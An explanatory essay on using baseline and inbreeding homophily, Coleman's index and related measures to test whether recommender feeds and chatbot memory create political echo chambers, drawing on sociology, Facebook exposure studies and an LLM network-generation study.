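# Baseline and Inbreeding Homophily as a Test of Whether AI Recommenders and Chatbots Create Echo Chambers

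## Homophily, echo chambers and the question the test should answer

Homophily is the tendency for ties or contacts to join people who share a trait, such as age, religion or, in what follows, political leaning. Suppose a conservative's social network feed shows 80 conservative posts for every 20 liberal ones. This could be because most people who post there are conservative, so a feed that picked posts at random would look much the same. The user may instead have looked for conservative posts, followed conservative accounts and scrolled past everything else. Or the recommender, the software that selects and orders the posts, may have supplied more conservative material than the user would have chosen unaided.

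Each explanation would produce the same feed but call for a different remedy. Changing the recommender would do little for a user who lives among a conservative majority, and it might only annoy one who chose the feed on purpose. More than one explanation can also apply at once, to different degrees, and this is probably the usual situation. Sociologists faced a version of this problem with friendships long before feeds existed, and they dealt with part of it by calculating how much similarity chance alone would produce. Researchers can make the same comparison for recommenders and, with some adjustment, for chatbots that draw on a person's earlier conversations. Whether this comparison can show that the software creates echo chambers is a harder question.

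### From friendship to a measure of chance

The word homophily first appeared in print in 1954, in "Friendship as Social Process", an essay by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton. The essay drew on research in two American housing projects. *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) uses Merton's archive to describe both: "Craftown", with some seven hundred white families in New Jersey, and "Hilltown", with about eight hundred black and white families in western Pennsylvania. Merton's team interviewed one member of almost every household and asked, among other things, for the names of their three closest friends. Lazarsfeld and Merton distinguished status homophily, friendship between people of similar social position (race, sex, education), from value homophily, friendship between people who hold similar values or opinions,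 including political ones.

Lazarsfeld and Merton's evidence for value homophily already included a comparison with chance. They sorted Hilltown's white residents by racial attitude using two survey questions, which asked whether black and white people should live together in housing projects and whether they got along in this one. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) reports that 34 percent were "liberal" (they favoured mixed housing and thought it worked), 21 percent "illiberal" and 45 percent "ambivalent". If liberals had chosen friends without regard to these attitudes, about 34 percent of their friendships would have been with other liberals, but the actual figure was 45 percent. For illiberals the gap was much smaller, 24 percent against an expected 21, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that Lazarsfeld and Merton conceded it was not statistically significant.

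Even among the liberals, more than half of all friendships reached outside the group, so an excess over chance is compatible with a good deal of mixing. The 34 percent also depends on the reference pool, meaning the set of people, posts or answers from which a researcher calculates chance. Lazarsfeld and Merton left out the black residents, about half the project, because 88 percent of them were liberal and too few held other views to allow a comparison. With everyone in the pool, liberals would have made up about 62 percent of it, and the white liberals' 45 percent would have fallen well short of chance. (Friendships hardly ever crossed the racial line, so a wider pool would scarcely have changed who the white liberals' friends were.)

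Lazarsfeld and Merton used "homophily" to describe a correlation between the attributes of friends, and left its cause open. In a footnote that Albrecht and colleagues quote, they called homophily and its opposite, heterophily, "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts". An unpublished 1949 manuscript by Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda went further and treated homophily as the result of social and cultural forces that operate in some communities and not in others. Albrecht and colleagues complain that later network science dropped this caution and used homophily as an explanation, a natural liking for one's own kind. This mistake is easy to make with political feeds, where a cluster of like-minded users can look like proof that they wanted to be grouped together.

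The terms for baseline and excess came later. *Birds of a Feather*, a review of the field by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), found that many researchers reported how alike people's contacts were without making clear whether the likeness came from the mix of people available or from selection among them. The review named the two components separately. Baseline homophily is the share of same-group contacts expected if people met at random in a stated pool. Inbreeding homophily, or "the excess" for short, is same-group contact above that baseline, whatever its cause. The term has no genetic meaning here. The excess includes the effects of clubs, workplaces and traits that go along with the one under study, so it does not by itself show that people chose their own kind.

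Baseline and inbreeding homophily can differ widely, as they do in American religion. Protestants marry and befriend one another at high rates largely because there are so many of them, and once group size is accounted for, they show the least inbreeding homophily of the religious groups that McPherson and colleagues compare. Jews made up less than 2 percent of the population in the figures they cite, yet 80 percent of Jewish marriages were to other Jews, and chance accounts for almost none of that. If 80 percent of a conservative's feed came from other conservatives on a platform with a large conservative majority, that might be nearly all baseline. Adults also tend to associate with people of their own political orientation, but McPherson and colleagues could not tell whether politics itself drew them together or other social characteristics that accompany political belief.

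### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Homophily concerns people's ties, whereas the worry about recommenders concerns what people are exposed to and whether any of it challenges their views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term echo chamber for settings in which repeated contact with like-minded people and sources reinforces an opinion. The activist Eli Pariser coined filter bubble for the case in which a personalised recommender causes the reinforcement by showing users content close to what they already believe. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as one concept, partly because Sunstein later added algorithms to his account.

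A more recent survey of computational definitions, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), defines echo chambers and filter bubbles separately. It places users and posts as points in one ideological space, in the simplest version a line from left to right, and gives conditions for each term that a researcher could check. A user is in an echo chamber if the feed draws its content from at least a minimum number of accounts, all within a small distance of the user's own position. A filter bubble exists if posts closer to the user's beliefs are more likely to appear and the posts that do appear vary little in position. The echo chamber definition therefore depends on who the user's neighbours are, while the filter bubble definition depends on how the software selects posts. Researchers still have to choose the thresholds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge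 that the field has no single canonical definition of an echo chamber.

Unlike inbreeding homophily, neither condition involves a comparison with chance. On a platform where nearly everybody is conservative, a conservative can be in an echo chamber even if their contacts are no more conservative than chance would produce. The liberals of Hilltown had a clearly larger share of liberal friends than chance would produce, but most of their friends thought differently. So a test for this excess cannot by itself show whether someone is in an echo chamber. It can establish how much like-mindedness there is beyond chance that the user or the software may have produced.

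In the broad sense, which is more useful for that purpose, an echo chamber is a setting where a person meets mostly views that lean the same way they do and little that challenges them, whatever the cause. By this standard the 80 percent feed is a borderline case. The 20 percent of its posts that are liberal could contain serious rebuttals, or they could be posts that circulate because conservatives enjoy mocking them. Hartmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that contact with opposing opinions can harden a person's own when it goes along with avoiding and discrediting the other side.

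Some of the disagreement over whether echo chambers exist arises because researchers measured different things. Of the 129 peer-reviewed studies that Hartmann and colleagues examined, 76 supported the hypothesis, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave it little or no support. The 76 found users clustered around shared values or beliefs, which is homophily. Studies of people's whole media diet, including newspapers and television, tended to find little support for it. Results can differ even for the same politicians. A study of the Catalan parliament on Twitter found segregated camps in the network of relations but not in the network of retweets. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the hypothesis on balance. That seems generous, because most of the studies looked at Twitter or Facebook, and a cluster of like-minded accounts doesn't show how much clustering chance would have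 produced or what else its members read.

### How a feed picks posts and how a chatbot uses memory

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommender code, so it makes a convenient example. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers candidate posts both from accounts the user follows and from strangers, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its code. It adds information about each post, its author and the viewer. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each candidate, and a weighted sum of the estimates becomes the post's score. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which follows a single post through the 2025 version of the code, filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag.

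*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the models, which only forecast reactions, from the company's decision about how much each reaction counts. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A 10 percent chance of a reply would have added 1.35 points to a post's score before the change and 0.5 after it.

No term in the sum represents political leaning. Congenial posts rise in the feed because the models predict, partly from the user's past engagement, that the user will react to them. A conservative who likes conservative posts will probably see more of them, while one who often argues with liberals might see more posts from liberals. A lower weight on replies would presumably reduce the second effect. Candidate selection matters too, since X's software finds some posts through a graph of past interactions or a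 similarity model, and both are likely to fetch more of what the user already engages with. TikTok and YouTube depend on recommenders, whereas WeChat's feed, as Wang and colleagues describe it, consists mainly of friends' posts with occasional advertisements. Because the user's ties mostly determine what appears there, a researcher who found an excess could attribute little of it to a recommender.

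A chatbot writes an answer instead of ranking posts, and it can personalise that answer using whatever the model can draw on besides the question. Chatbot memory lets it use a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this feature developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024 the system kept short notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 it began to draw on past chats through a background process, and a rebuilt version in 2026 keeps an updated summary that the user can read and correct. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can now also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, though it looks for personal context only when that is likely to improve a response. It may also use that context to word a web search, so memory can affect the material behind an answer as well as its phrasing.

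OpenAI illustrates ChatGPT's memory feature with pairs of answers to the same question. Asked what to buy for automatic flash on an underwater camera, ChatGPT without memory writes a general checklist, while ChatGPT with memory names a trigger that fits the user's Sony camera and housing. The examples cover cameras, travel and diet, not politics, but a feature that can recall that a user is vegetarian could just as well recall that the user is conservative. Researchers can compare personalised answers with those given when memory is off or in an unpersonalised temporary chat.

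### Subtracting chance, then finding the cause

The first of the test's two steps is to subtract the share that chance would produce. If 60 percent of the political posts on the conservative user's platform lean conservative, random selection would fill about 60 percent of the feed with them, leaving 20 of the 80 percentage points as excess. If 80 percent of the platform's political posts lean conservative, there is no excess. The feed may still be an echo chamber, but there is no sign that the user's taste or the recommender made it one, though their effects could have cancelled out.

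Finding what caused the remainder is harder than subtracting chance. The subtraction takes a count of the feed and a defensible pool. People can argue over the pool, but once they agree on one, anyone can repeat the calculation. Nobody can tell from the 20 points alone what produced them. A recommender like X's works from what the user has done before, so a taste for conservative posts and a supply of them appear together in the data, and each may have reinforced the other for years. Wang and colleagues stress that exposure, what the system shows, is distinct from preference, what the user likes or clicks. Ordinary platform records mix the two, because nobody can click on a post that never appeared. Hartmann and colleagues found it still unclear how recommenders interact with selective exposure, people's habit of choosing what they already agree with, because earlier studies had concentrated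 on one or the other.

To attribute any of the excess to the software, a researcher has to know what the same person would have received from a different system, such as a chronological feed. For a chatbot, the comparison is the same model's answer to the same question with memory off. That answer also has to serve as the chance baseline, because with only one user and one source there is no pool of contacts from which to calculate it.

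## Calculating chance clustering and the excess over it

The conservative user's excess of 20 percentage points (80 percent against a baseline of 60) is hard to interpret alone. The largest possible excess over that baseline is 40 points, so this user's excess is half the maximum. A user whose side supplied 10 percent of the posts could have the same 20-point excess and still see mostly posts from the other side. Researchers have proposed several indices that measure same-group contact relative to chance, and two of them can rank the same pair of groups in opposite order.

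In an invented network of 1,000 users, 700 lean left and 300 lean right. Each user has ten mutual ties, like friendships. Eighty percent of left users' ties are with other left users, and this figure also determines how many of right users' ties are with each other. Each tie has two ends, one at each user it connects. Left users have 7,000 of these ends, 1,400 of which belong to ties with right users. Those ties also take up 1,400 of right users' 3,000 ends, leaving 1,600, or 53 percent, for ties between right users.

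Each index combines two quantities. The group share, w, is the group's fraction of the reference pool, here 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right (which pool to use is a separate decision, and here it is simply the 1,000 users). The observed same-group share, H, is the fraction of the group's ties that stay inside it, here 0.80 and 0.53. In the notation of Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, there is an excess whenever H > w, so both sides show one. Four common measures of its size give these results:

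| Measure | Formula | Value at chance | Value with no cross-side ties | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | H | w | 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Ratio | H/w | 1 | 1/w | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Coleman's index | (H − w)/(1 − w) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| External-internal index | (E − I)/(E + I) | 1 − 2w | −1 | −0.60 | −0.07 |

### What each measure gives

The raw share runs from 0, when none of a group's ties are to its own members, to 1, when all of them are. The left looks much more closed than the right by this measure, but if users had chosen ties at random, left users would still have had 70 percent left ties and right users only 30 percent right ties.

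The ratio corrects for this by dividing H by the baseline, w. A ratio of 1 means same-side ties are as common as chance would give, and 0 means there are none. By this measure the right looks more closed, with 1.78 times as many same-side ties as chance would give, against 1.14 for the left. However, the ratio's maximum depends on the size of the group. H cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/w, which is 1.43 for the left and 3.33 for the right. The left could not reach 1.78 even if it had no ties to the other side.

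In 1958 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure that divides the excess by the largest excess the group could have, so that 0 means chance and 1 means complete separation. The left's excess is 10 points out of a possible 30 and the right's is 23 out of a possible 70, so both score 0.33. Currarini and colleagues illustrate the need for this adjustment with two groups that make up 95 percent and 5 percent of a population, each with 96 percent of its friendships inside the group. Coleman's index is 0.20 for the large group and 0.96 for the small one.

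The formula needs changing when a group has fewer same-side ties than expected by chance. For a group with 5 percent of the pool, the index cannot fall below about −0.05, even if its members avoid each other completely. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) uses a version that divides by w whenever H is below w, so that complete avoidance scores −1. In one American high school that Currarini and colleagues describe, white and black students each had 85 percent of their friendships within their group, and scored 0.69 and 0.76 respectively. Hispanic students made up 5 percent of the school, but only 2 percent of their friends were Hispanic, which gives −0.6 on the below-chance version. There were only 13 Hispanic students, so one or two more friendships could have changed that score considerably.

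The external-internal index, or E-I index, compares the number of ties between groups (E) with the number inside them (I). It runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. The invented network has 1,400 external ties and 3,600 internal ones, which gives −0.44 overall. A score of 0 means equal numbers of the two kinds of tie, not neutral mixing, and *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) lists this among the index's drawbacks. Random mixing would give −0.16 in this network and −0.81 in one with a 95 to 5 split. The E-I index is the raw share of internal ties on a different scale, so it also fails to correct for group sizes.

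### Why the measures disagree

The simplest way to see the disagreement is to count the missing ties between left and right. If politics played no part, 2,100 of the 5,000 ties would connect the two sides. Only 1,400 do, so 700 are missing. That is a third of the expected number, which gives Coleman's 0.33. This value must be the same for both sides because each tie between left and right counts for both.

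The same 700 missing cross-group ties give each group 700 more internal tie ends than expected by chance. The left has 5,600 instead of 4,900, and the right has 1,600 instead of 900. That is a gain of 14 percent on the left and 78 percent on the right. The ratio measures this percentage gain. The raw share is calculated without the expected numbers.

All of these figures are correct. A right-leaning user in this network meets allies almost twice as often as chance would suggest, and the ratio describes that fairly. But the ratio is a poor guide to which side is more closed, because the two sides are equally separated. Coleman's index is the better default for comparing groups of different sizes.

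The ratio and the index can rank groups differently in real data. In *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks*, Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues (2018) calculated how often physics papers cite their own subfield, using only citations that the papers did not seem to have picked up from another paper's references. Papers on gases and plasmas were 2 percent of the total, and 43 percent of these citations stayed in the subfield. For nuclear physics the figures were 8 and 69 percent. The ratio is higher for gases and plasmas, at roughly 21 against 9, while Coleman's index is higher for nuclear physics, at 0.67 against 0.42.

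In *Measuring the Graph Concordance of Locally Dependent Observations*, Song (2017) interprets Coleman's index as the correlation between the labels at the two ends of a tie. The index equals this correlation under certain conditions, one of which is that everybody has the same number of ties. Song applied a measure of this kind to social networks in Indian villages and found about 0.57 to 0.59 for belonging to a minority caste or tribe, but 0.11 to 0.14 for a household's decision on microfinance. Compared with these values, 0.33 is a moderate amount of sorting.

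Coleman's index still depends partly on group size. Bramoullé and colleagues model two groups that each have a favourite location, where people meet whoever else is present. If everyone spends 80 percent of the time at their own group's location, the index for these meetings is 0.36 with equal groups, 0.32 with a 70 to 30 split, and 0.10 with a 95 to 5 split, where the larger group makes up most of the people at both locations. Currarini and colleagues found a similar pattern in 84 American high schools, where the excess was greatest for racial groups of middling size and almost absent for very small or very large ones. A lower score on a platform with very unequal groups is therefore weak evidence that its users or its software sort people less.

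### When one side has more ties

So far every user has had ten ties, but real groups differ in how many they have. In the high schools, members of small minorities had about six friends each, while members of large majorities had more than eight. This affects chance clustering because a tie formed at random is more likely to reach someone who has many ties.

Suppose the 300 right users have 20 ties each and the 700 left users still have 10. Right users then hold 6,000 of the 13,000 tie ends, or 46 percent. If someone cut every tie in half and joined the halves at random, left users would have 54 percent left ties and right users 46 percent right ties. If the baselines were the groups' shares of users, 70 and 30 percent, left users would seem to avoid their own side (−0.23) and right users to seek out theirs (0.23), even though politics played no part in forming the ties. The correct baseline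 here is each group's share of tie ends.

*Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) uses this reshuffling to estimate homophily, h. It keeps each group's total number of tie ends fixed and counts the ways of joining them that produce each possible number of cross-group ties. It then weights each arrangement by a factor of h for every tie within a group and 1 − h for every tie between groups. The estimate of h is the value that makes the observed number of cross-group ties most likely. A value of 0.5 is neutral, 1 means that ties form only within groups, and anything below 0.5 means that people lean towards the other group.

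For large networks there is a close approximation that needs only a few counts:

h = 1 / (1 + C/√(A × B))

A and B are the numbers of tie ends that stay inside each group, and C is the number of ties between the groups. In the original example, A = 5,600, B = 1,600 and C = 1,400, which gives h = 0.68. This means a same-side tie carries about 2.1 times the weight of a cross-side one. Randomly reshuffling the active version of the network gives exactly 0.5, as expected when ties are random.

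The method also gives a confidence interval, which the simple indices lack. For the example's 5,000 ties, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.70. With only 500 ties in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.64 to 0.73. The interval accounts for chance in who tied to whom, but it does not account for a badly chosen pool or wrong labels. Sajjadi and colleagues call h a preference, but the data don't justify that term, because people who were mostly offered same-side contacts would produce the same number.

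Sajjadi and colleagues tested the method on artificial networks in which they had set h themselves. Newcomers joined one at a time and chose among existing members with a known bias towards their own group. The method recovered this bias closely across different group sizes and levels of activity. It also worked when newcomers favoured people who already had many ties, probably because counting tie ends already accounts for popularity. Coleman's index did not recover the bias, partly because it implies a different model of how ties form. An index of 0.33 describes people who reserve a third of their ties for their own group and form the rest at random, whereas in the artificial networks a fixed factor made each potential contact more or less attractive.

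The estimate was less accurate when newcomers formed many of their ties with friends of friends. It then differed from the true value by as much as 0.3, mainly in networks where people preferred the other group. That error seems large on a scale from 0 to 1, since it would make a strong preference for the other group (0.2) look neutral (0.5), though Sajjadi and colleagues describe it as relatively small. The estimate moved much less in networks where people preferred their own group, which is the usual case.

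Even there the effect on the excess can be considerable. In the invented network, a left user's friend leans left 80 percent of the time, but a friend's friend does so only 73 percent of the time, because some of the routes pass through right users, who have more right-leaning friends. In the model of Bramoullé and colleagues, if half of all new ties went to friends of friends and the other half kept the original bias, the left users' same-side share would settle at 76 percent. The excess on Coleman's index would fall by 40 percent, from 0.33 to 0.20, while h would fall by only about 10 percent, from 0.68 to about 0.61. The users' own bias would not have changed.

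Unlike friendship, exposure in a feed runs one way. A left-leaning post can appear in any number of feeds, and a left user can see right-leaning posts without changing what right users see. The arithmetic that fixed the right's figure at 53 percent therefore no longer applies, and the two sides can have quite different scores on Coleman's index. The conservative feed with 80 percent against a baseline of 60 scores 0.5, whatever liberals on the same platform see. For one-way ties, Sajjadi and colleagues estimate a separate preference for each group. In a test with 1,000 artificial users, they recovered the two values they had set, 0.4 and 0.6.

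### When the political labels are wrong

All of these calculations require knowing which way each person leans. On a large platform, researchers usually have to guess, using a classifier that predicts politics from names, text or behaviour. Random errors in these predictions tend to make the network look less clustered than it is, because a mistake at either end of a tie can make a same-side tie look cross-side, and there are more same-side ties than cross-side ones.

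When the two groups are equal in size, Coleman's index is the average product of the labels at the two ends of each tie, with left users labeled +1 and right users −1. The product is +1 for a same-side tie and −1 for a cross-side tie. A classifier that is wrong with probability e flips the sign of a label that often, so on average the measured label is 1 − 2e times the true one. Each tie has two labels, so if the errors are independent, the measured excess is the true excess times (1 − 2e)². An error rate of 10 percent leaves 64 percent of the excess, 20 percent leaves 36 percent, and 30 percent leaves 16 percent.

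For example, if 80 percent of ties in a network with two equal groups join people on the same side, the true index is 0.60. If 10 percent of people were misclassified, the measured share of same-side ties would be 69 percent and the index 0.38. The index shrinks slightly more, proportionally, when the groups are unequal. In the 700/300 network, the same error rate would make the left appear to have 660 members and lower the index from 0.33 to 0.20. Errors distort feed measurements less if users report their own politics and only the posts need a classifier, since only one of the two labels can then be wrong. In a balanced pool, misclassifying 10 percent of posts would leave 80 percent of the excess.

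Berry and colleagues measured how much classification errors distort the index in simulated networks of 10,000 people, with a minority of one fifth and a classifier that was wrong 20 percent of the time. The true index averaged 0.42, and the uncorrected estimates were too low by 0.35 on average, or about 83 percent. One reason the underestimate was so large is that the errors raised the minority's apparent share of the network from 20 to around 30 percent, which raised the baseline, while also lowering the same-side share. Tripling the sample size hardly changed the underestimate, because the uncorrected estimate was converging on the wrong value.

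A researcher who knows how often the classifier mistakes each group for the other can estimate the true ties from the measured ones. With equal groups and a symmetric error rate e, this means dividing the measured excess by (1 − 2e)². In the simulations, the correction removed almost all the bias but made the estimates noisier, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The original error was large enough to make the correction worthwhile, though it helped less when the classifier was wrong 30 percent of the time.

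It is harder to assume that classification errors are independent. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Homophily in Social Networks Using Dyadic Predictions*, point out that mistakes may be more common among people with many ties, and that a classifier may make similar mistakes about people who are connected. In their simulations, the usual approach of labelling people one by one underestimated the same-group share by 5 to 10 percent. The effect on the excess is proportionally larger because the excess is only part of the share. If the left users' 80 percent share were underestimated by 7.5 percent, it would come out as 74 percent, and their excess over the baseline would shrink from 10 points to 4.

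A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show how biased its estimate of homophily will be. Two of the models that Berry and colleagues compared labelled 86.7 and 85.9 percent of people correctly, yet the bias in the second one's estimate was three times as large. To correct the bias, they draw a random sample of ties, establish the politics of both people in each, and train the model to classify pairs. This gave unbiased estimates, although they can be noisy and the labelling is expensive. A classifier that infers politics from the accounts a person follows might instead exaggerate the excess, since the ties then help to determine the labels.

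### Networks built by language models

In a simulated population the labels and the pool are known exactly, which removes two of these problems. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) gave three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a roster of 50 invented people, each with a gender, age, race, religion, party and set of interests, and had the models decide who would be friends with whom. They varied the country in the prompt, its language and the way of asking. Sometimes the model chose friends for one person at a time, and sometimes it drew up the whole network in a single answer. They produced 192 networks.

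Kilaru and colleagues calculated the ratio for a whole network at once, dividing the share of ties that join people with the same trait by the share expected at random from the roster. (The invented 700/300 network has 72 percent same-side ties against 58 expected, a ratio of 1.24.) Their roster had 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so chance would put about 49 percent of ties within a party. In the networks that used an American setting and four different prompt languages, the ratio for party ranged from 1.57 to 1.79, so roughly 77 to 88 percent of friendships were within a party. Kilaru and colleagues conclude that this exceeds the political homophily researchers have observed on real platforms.

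Every condition used the same 50 people, which kept the baseline fixed. If each country had had its own set of people, a change in the ratio could have reflected a different mix of parties or religions. With the same people throughout, any consistent change must come from the prompt or the model. Hindi prompts, for instance, raised the ratio for religion to as much as 1.74, while the ratio for party hardly depended on the language. The models chose every tie and no users had preferences of their own, so the excess came entirely from how the models responded to the descriptions and prompts. It is unclear whether a chatbot would sort real people the same way, since these prompts stated everyone's party outright.

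Even with a fixed roster, ratios for different traits aren't directly comparable, because the maximum possible ratio depends on how often the trait would match by chance. When the mid-sized model generated the whole network in one answer, shared interests had a higher average ratio (2.11) than party (1.61). But only 4.6 percent of pairs would share interests by chance, so about 10 percent of ties joined people with the same interests, against 79 percent for party. On Coleman's scale, that would be about 0.05 for interests and 0.59 for party.

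Kilaru and colleagues acknowledge limits in their design. They ran each condition only twice, and a group of 50 people includes very few members of any small minority. The two parties were also nearly equal in size, so the study cannot show how strongly the same models would sort a population split 70 to 30.

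## Choosing the pool from which chance is measured

In a country split evenly between left and right, a right-leaning user joins a platform where 95 percent of users lean right, and 95 percent of the user's contacts there lean right too. Coleman's index takes the excess of same-leaning contacts over the share expected by chance and divides it by the largest excess possible. This user scores 0 if chance means a random draw from the platform and 0.90 if it means a random draw from the country. Both scores are correct, because the contacts match what random matching would produce on the platform but not across the country. A left-leaning user of the same platform with equally random contacts would score −0.90 against the country, so the 0.90 comes entirely from who joined the platform.

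Researchers who study workplaces face the same choice. McPherson and colleagues cite a national survey in which 34 percent of American workplaces were entirely white. A white employee in such a workplace has only white colleagues, which is what chance would produce within the workplace but considerably more than it would produce across the country. McPherson and colleagues count this as part of the excess because their widest pool is the whole population. If a researcher uses the workplace as the pool instead, the same hiring pattern becomes part of the baseline. Choosing a pool therefore means deciding which causes to count as chance, and the calculation does not determine that choice.

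### From the public to the click

The possible pools for a feed range from the whole public to the posts a user clicks, each narrowed from the one before. The table uses the example of the conservative user whose feed is 80 percent conservative on a platform that is 60 percent conservative. The other shares are invented.

| Pool | Conservative share | Who narrowed it | Score of the 80 percent feed against this pool |
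|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 50% | Nobody | 0.60 |
| The platform's users | 60% | People who joined, left or stayed away | 0.50 |
| Accounts followed | 75% | The user, helped by the platform's suggestions | 0.20 |
| Posts available that day | 78% | The people who posted | 0.09 |
| Posts shown | 80% | The recommender, and the user's scrolling | 0 |
| Posts clicked | 85% | The user, choosing from what the feed offered | (comes after the feed) |

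Coleman's index is the fraction of expected cross-side content that is missing, so the stages can be combined by multiplying the fractions that remain after each one. Liberals supply 50 percent of the first pool and 40 percent of the next, so the sorting of people onto the platform removed a fifth of the liberal content. The choice of accounts removed 37.5 percent of what was left, the habits of the people who posted removed 12 percent of the remainder, and the ranking removed about 9 percent of the rest. The product (0.80 × 0.625 × 0.88 × 0.91) is 0.40, so the index measured against the public is 0.60. A researcher who takes the followed accounts as the pool gets 0.20, because that baseline already includes the effects of the first two stages.

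The pools nest this way only when all the posts in a feed come from accounts the user follows. X's For You feed also draws on other accounts, so the posts available to a user include much of the platform, and the accounts they follow are just one influence on which posts appear.

### The Facebook funnel in 2014

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured several of these stages for the same people in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). The study analysed six months of records from 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology in their profiles. The researchers used a classifier to separate hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment, and kept the 226,000 hard-news stories that at least 20 of these users had shared. They scored each story by the average ideology of the people who shared it, regardless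 of its text, and called it cross-cutting if its score put it on the opposite side from the person receiving it.

Friends sharing these stories created 3.8 billion potential exposures, of which 903 million appeared on a screen and 59 million led to a click. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), the company's summary of the work, gives the cross-cutting share at every stage. The "missing" columns show how far each share falls below the share from random users, which is Coleman's index if everything that isn't cross-cutting counts as congenial.

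| Where the hard news came from | Liberals: cross-cutting | Liberals: missing | Conservatives: cross-cutting | Conservatives: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 45% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Friends | 23% | 0.49 | 34% | 0.15 |
| The feed | 22% | 0.51 | 33% | 0.18 |
| Clicks | 20% | 0.56 | 29% | 0.28 |

Liberals' feeds score 0.51 against random users but only about 0.04 against their friends' posts. For conservatives, the two scores are 0.18 and 0.03. People who agree on all these facts could still cite the scores against random users to argue that Facebook users are surrounded by like-minded people, or the scores against friends' posts to argue that the ranking software is not to blame.

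The data also show that a pool of people can differ from a pool of posts. For the median conservative, 18 percent of the friends who stated an ideology were liberal, yet 34 percent of the hard news that conservatives' friends shared was cross-cutting. Liberals had fewer friends who shared stories from the other side than conservatives did. Posts are the better unit for a feed, because a friend who never posts contributes nothing to it.

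Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices did more than algorithms to limit exposure to opposing views. This holds for conservatives, who were 17 percent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on one that matched their views, while ranking made them only 5 percent less likely to see a cross-cutting story. For liberals, ranking had the larger effect, at 8 percent compared with 6 percent for clicking. The click figures adjust for a story's position in the feed, since links further down get fewer clicks whatever their politics. A summary that *Science* printed with the paper gave far larger reductions, 15 percent from ranking and 70 percent from clicking, which don't match the paper's results.

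The users were also a selected group. According to a follow-up note by the same researchers, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), only 25 percent of active American adults on Facebook stated an identifiable ideology. These users logged in more often than others and were more likely to be men. Those with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting content at every stage, so the excess for a typical user was probably smaller than the table suggests.

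### The funnel in 2020

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election to compare three audiences for each piece of political news. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) defines the potential audience as everyone who could have seen the news in their feed, the exposed audience as everyone who did see it, and the engaged audience as everyone who clicked, reacted, commented or reshared. The data covered 640,000 links from 35,000 websites. Political news with a link made up only 3.9 percent of what users saw.

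The main measure used by González-Bailón and colleagues, the segregation index, is the average conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives see, minus the average conservative share of the audience for news that liberals see. It is 0 when both sides see the same news in the same proportions and 1 when they have no news in common. With two groups it equals Coleman's index, with shared audiences in place of ties. The pool is thus the political news circulating on Facebook. For exposed audiences, grouped by website, the index was about 0.35, close to the 0.33 of the invented 700/300 network. They reported that it rose from potential to exposed to engaged audiences, which suggests that both the ranking and users' reactions increased segregation.

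Solomon Messing, who had co-written the 2015 study and since left Facebook, disputed the finding about ranking. In a 2023 letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, he pointed out that the rise in segregation after ranking appears when researchers group links by website. All of YouTube then counts as one source, although it carries both far-left and far-right videos. When each link counts separately, segregation is higher both before and after ranking, but the two levels do not differ meaningfully. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average hides opposite effects, because ranking increased segregation for news that friends and Pages shared and greatly reduced it for news from Groups. They also found that the cluster of news with an almost wholly conservative audience grew after ranking, whether they counted by website or by link.

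Counting each link seems right, and by that measure the ranking's net effect on segregation in 2020 was close to zero. But the average combines mixed results, which still matter to a user who sees mostly friends' posts and belongs to no Groups.

### Friends' posts as a neutral pool

Both studies measured the ranking against an inventory of posts from a user's friends and, in 2020, also from Pages and Groups. But Facebook also recommends friends, Pages and Groups, which can change what is in the inventory. If those recommendations favour like-minded accounts, they have already narrowed the inventory, and the comparison counts their effect as part of the baseline.

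Messing accepts this criticism of the 2015 paper, writing in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the claim about individual choice ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations. The essay also quotes the supplement to the 2023 study, which describes the inventory as the result of "another curation process", partly social and partly algorithmic. The size of this effect is unknown. Iyer reports that Pages and Groups were considerably more segregated than friends, and the researchers took this to mean that people choose Pages and Groups more for their politics. The suggestions for Pages and Groups could also be more political, and the funnel data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

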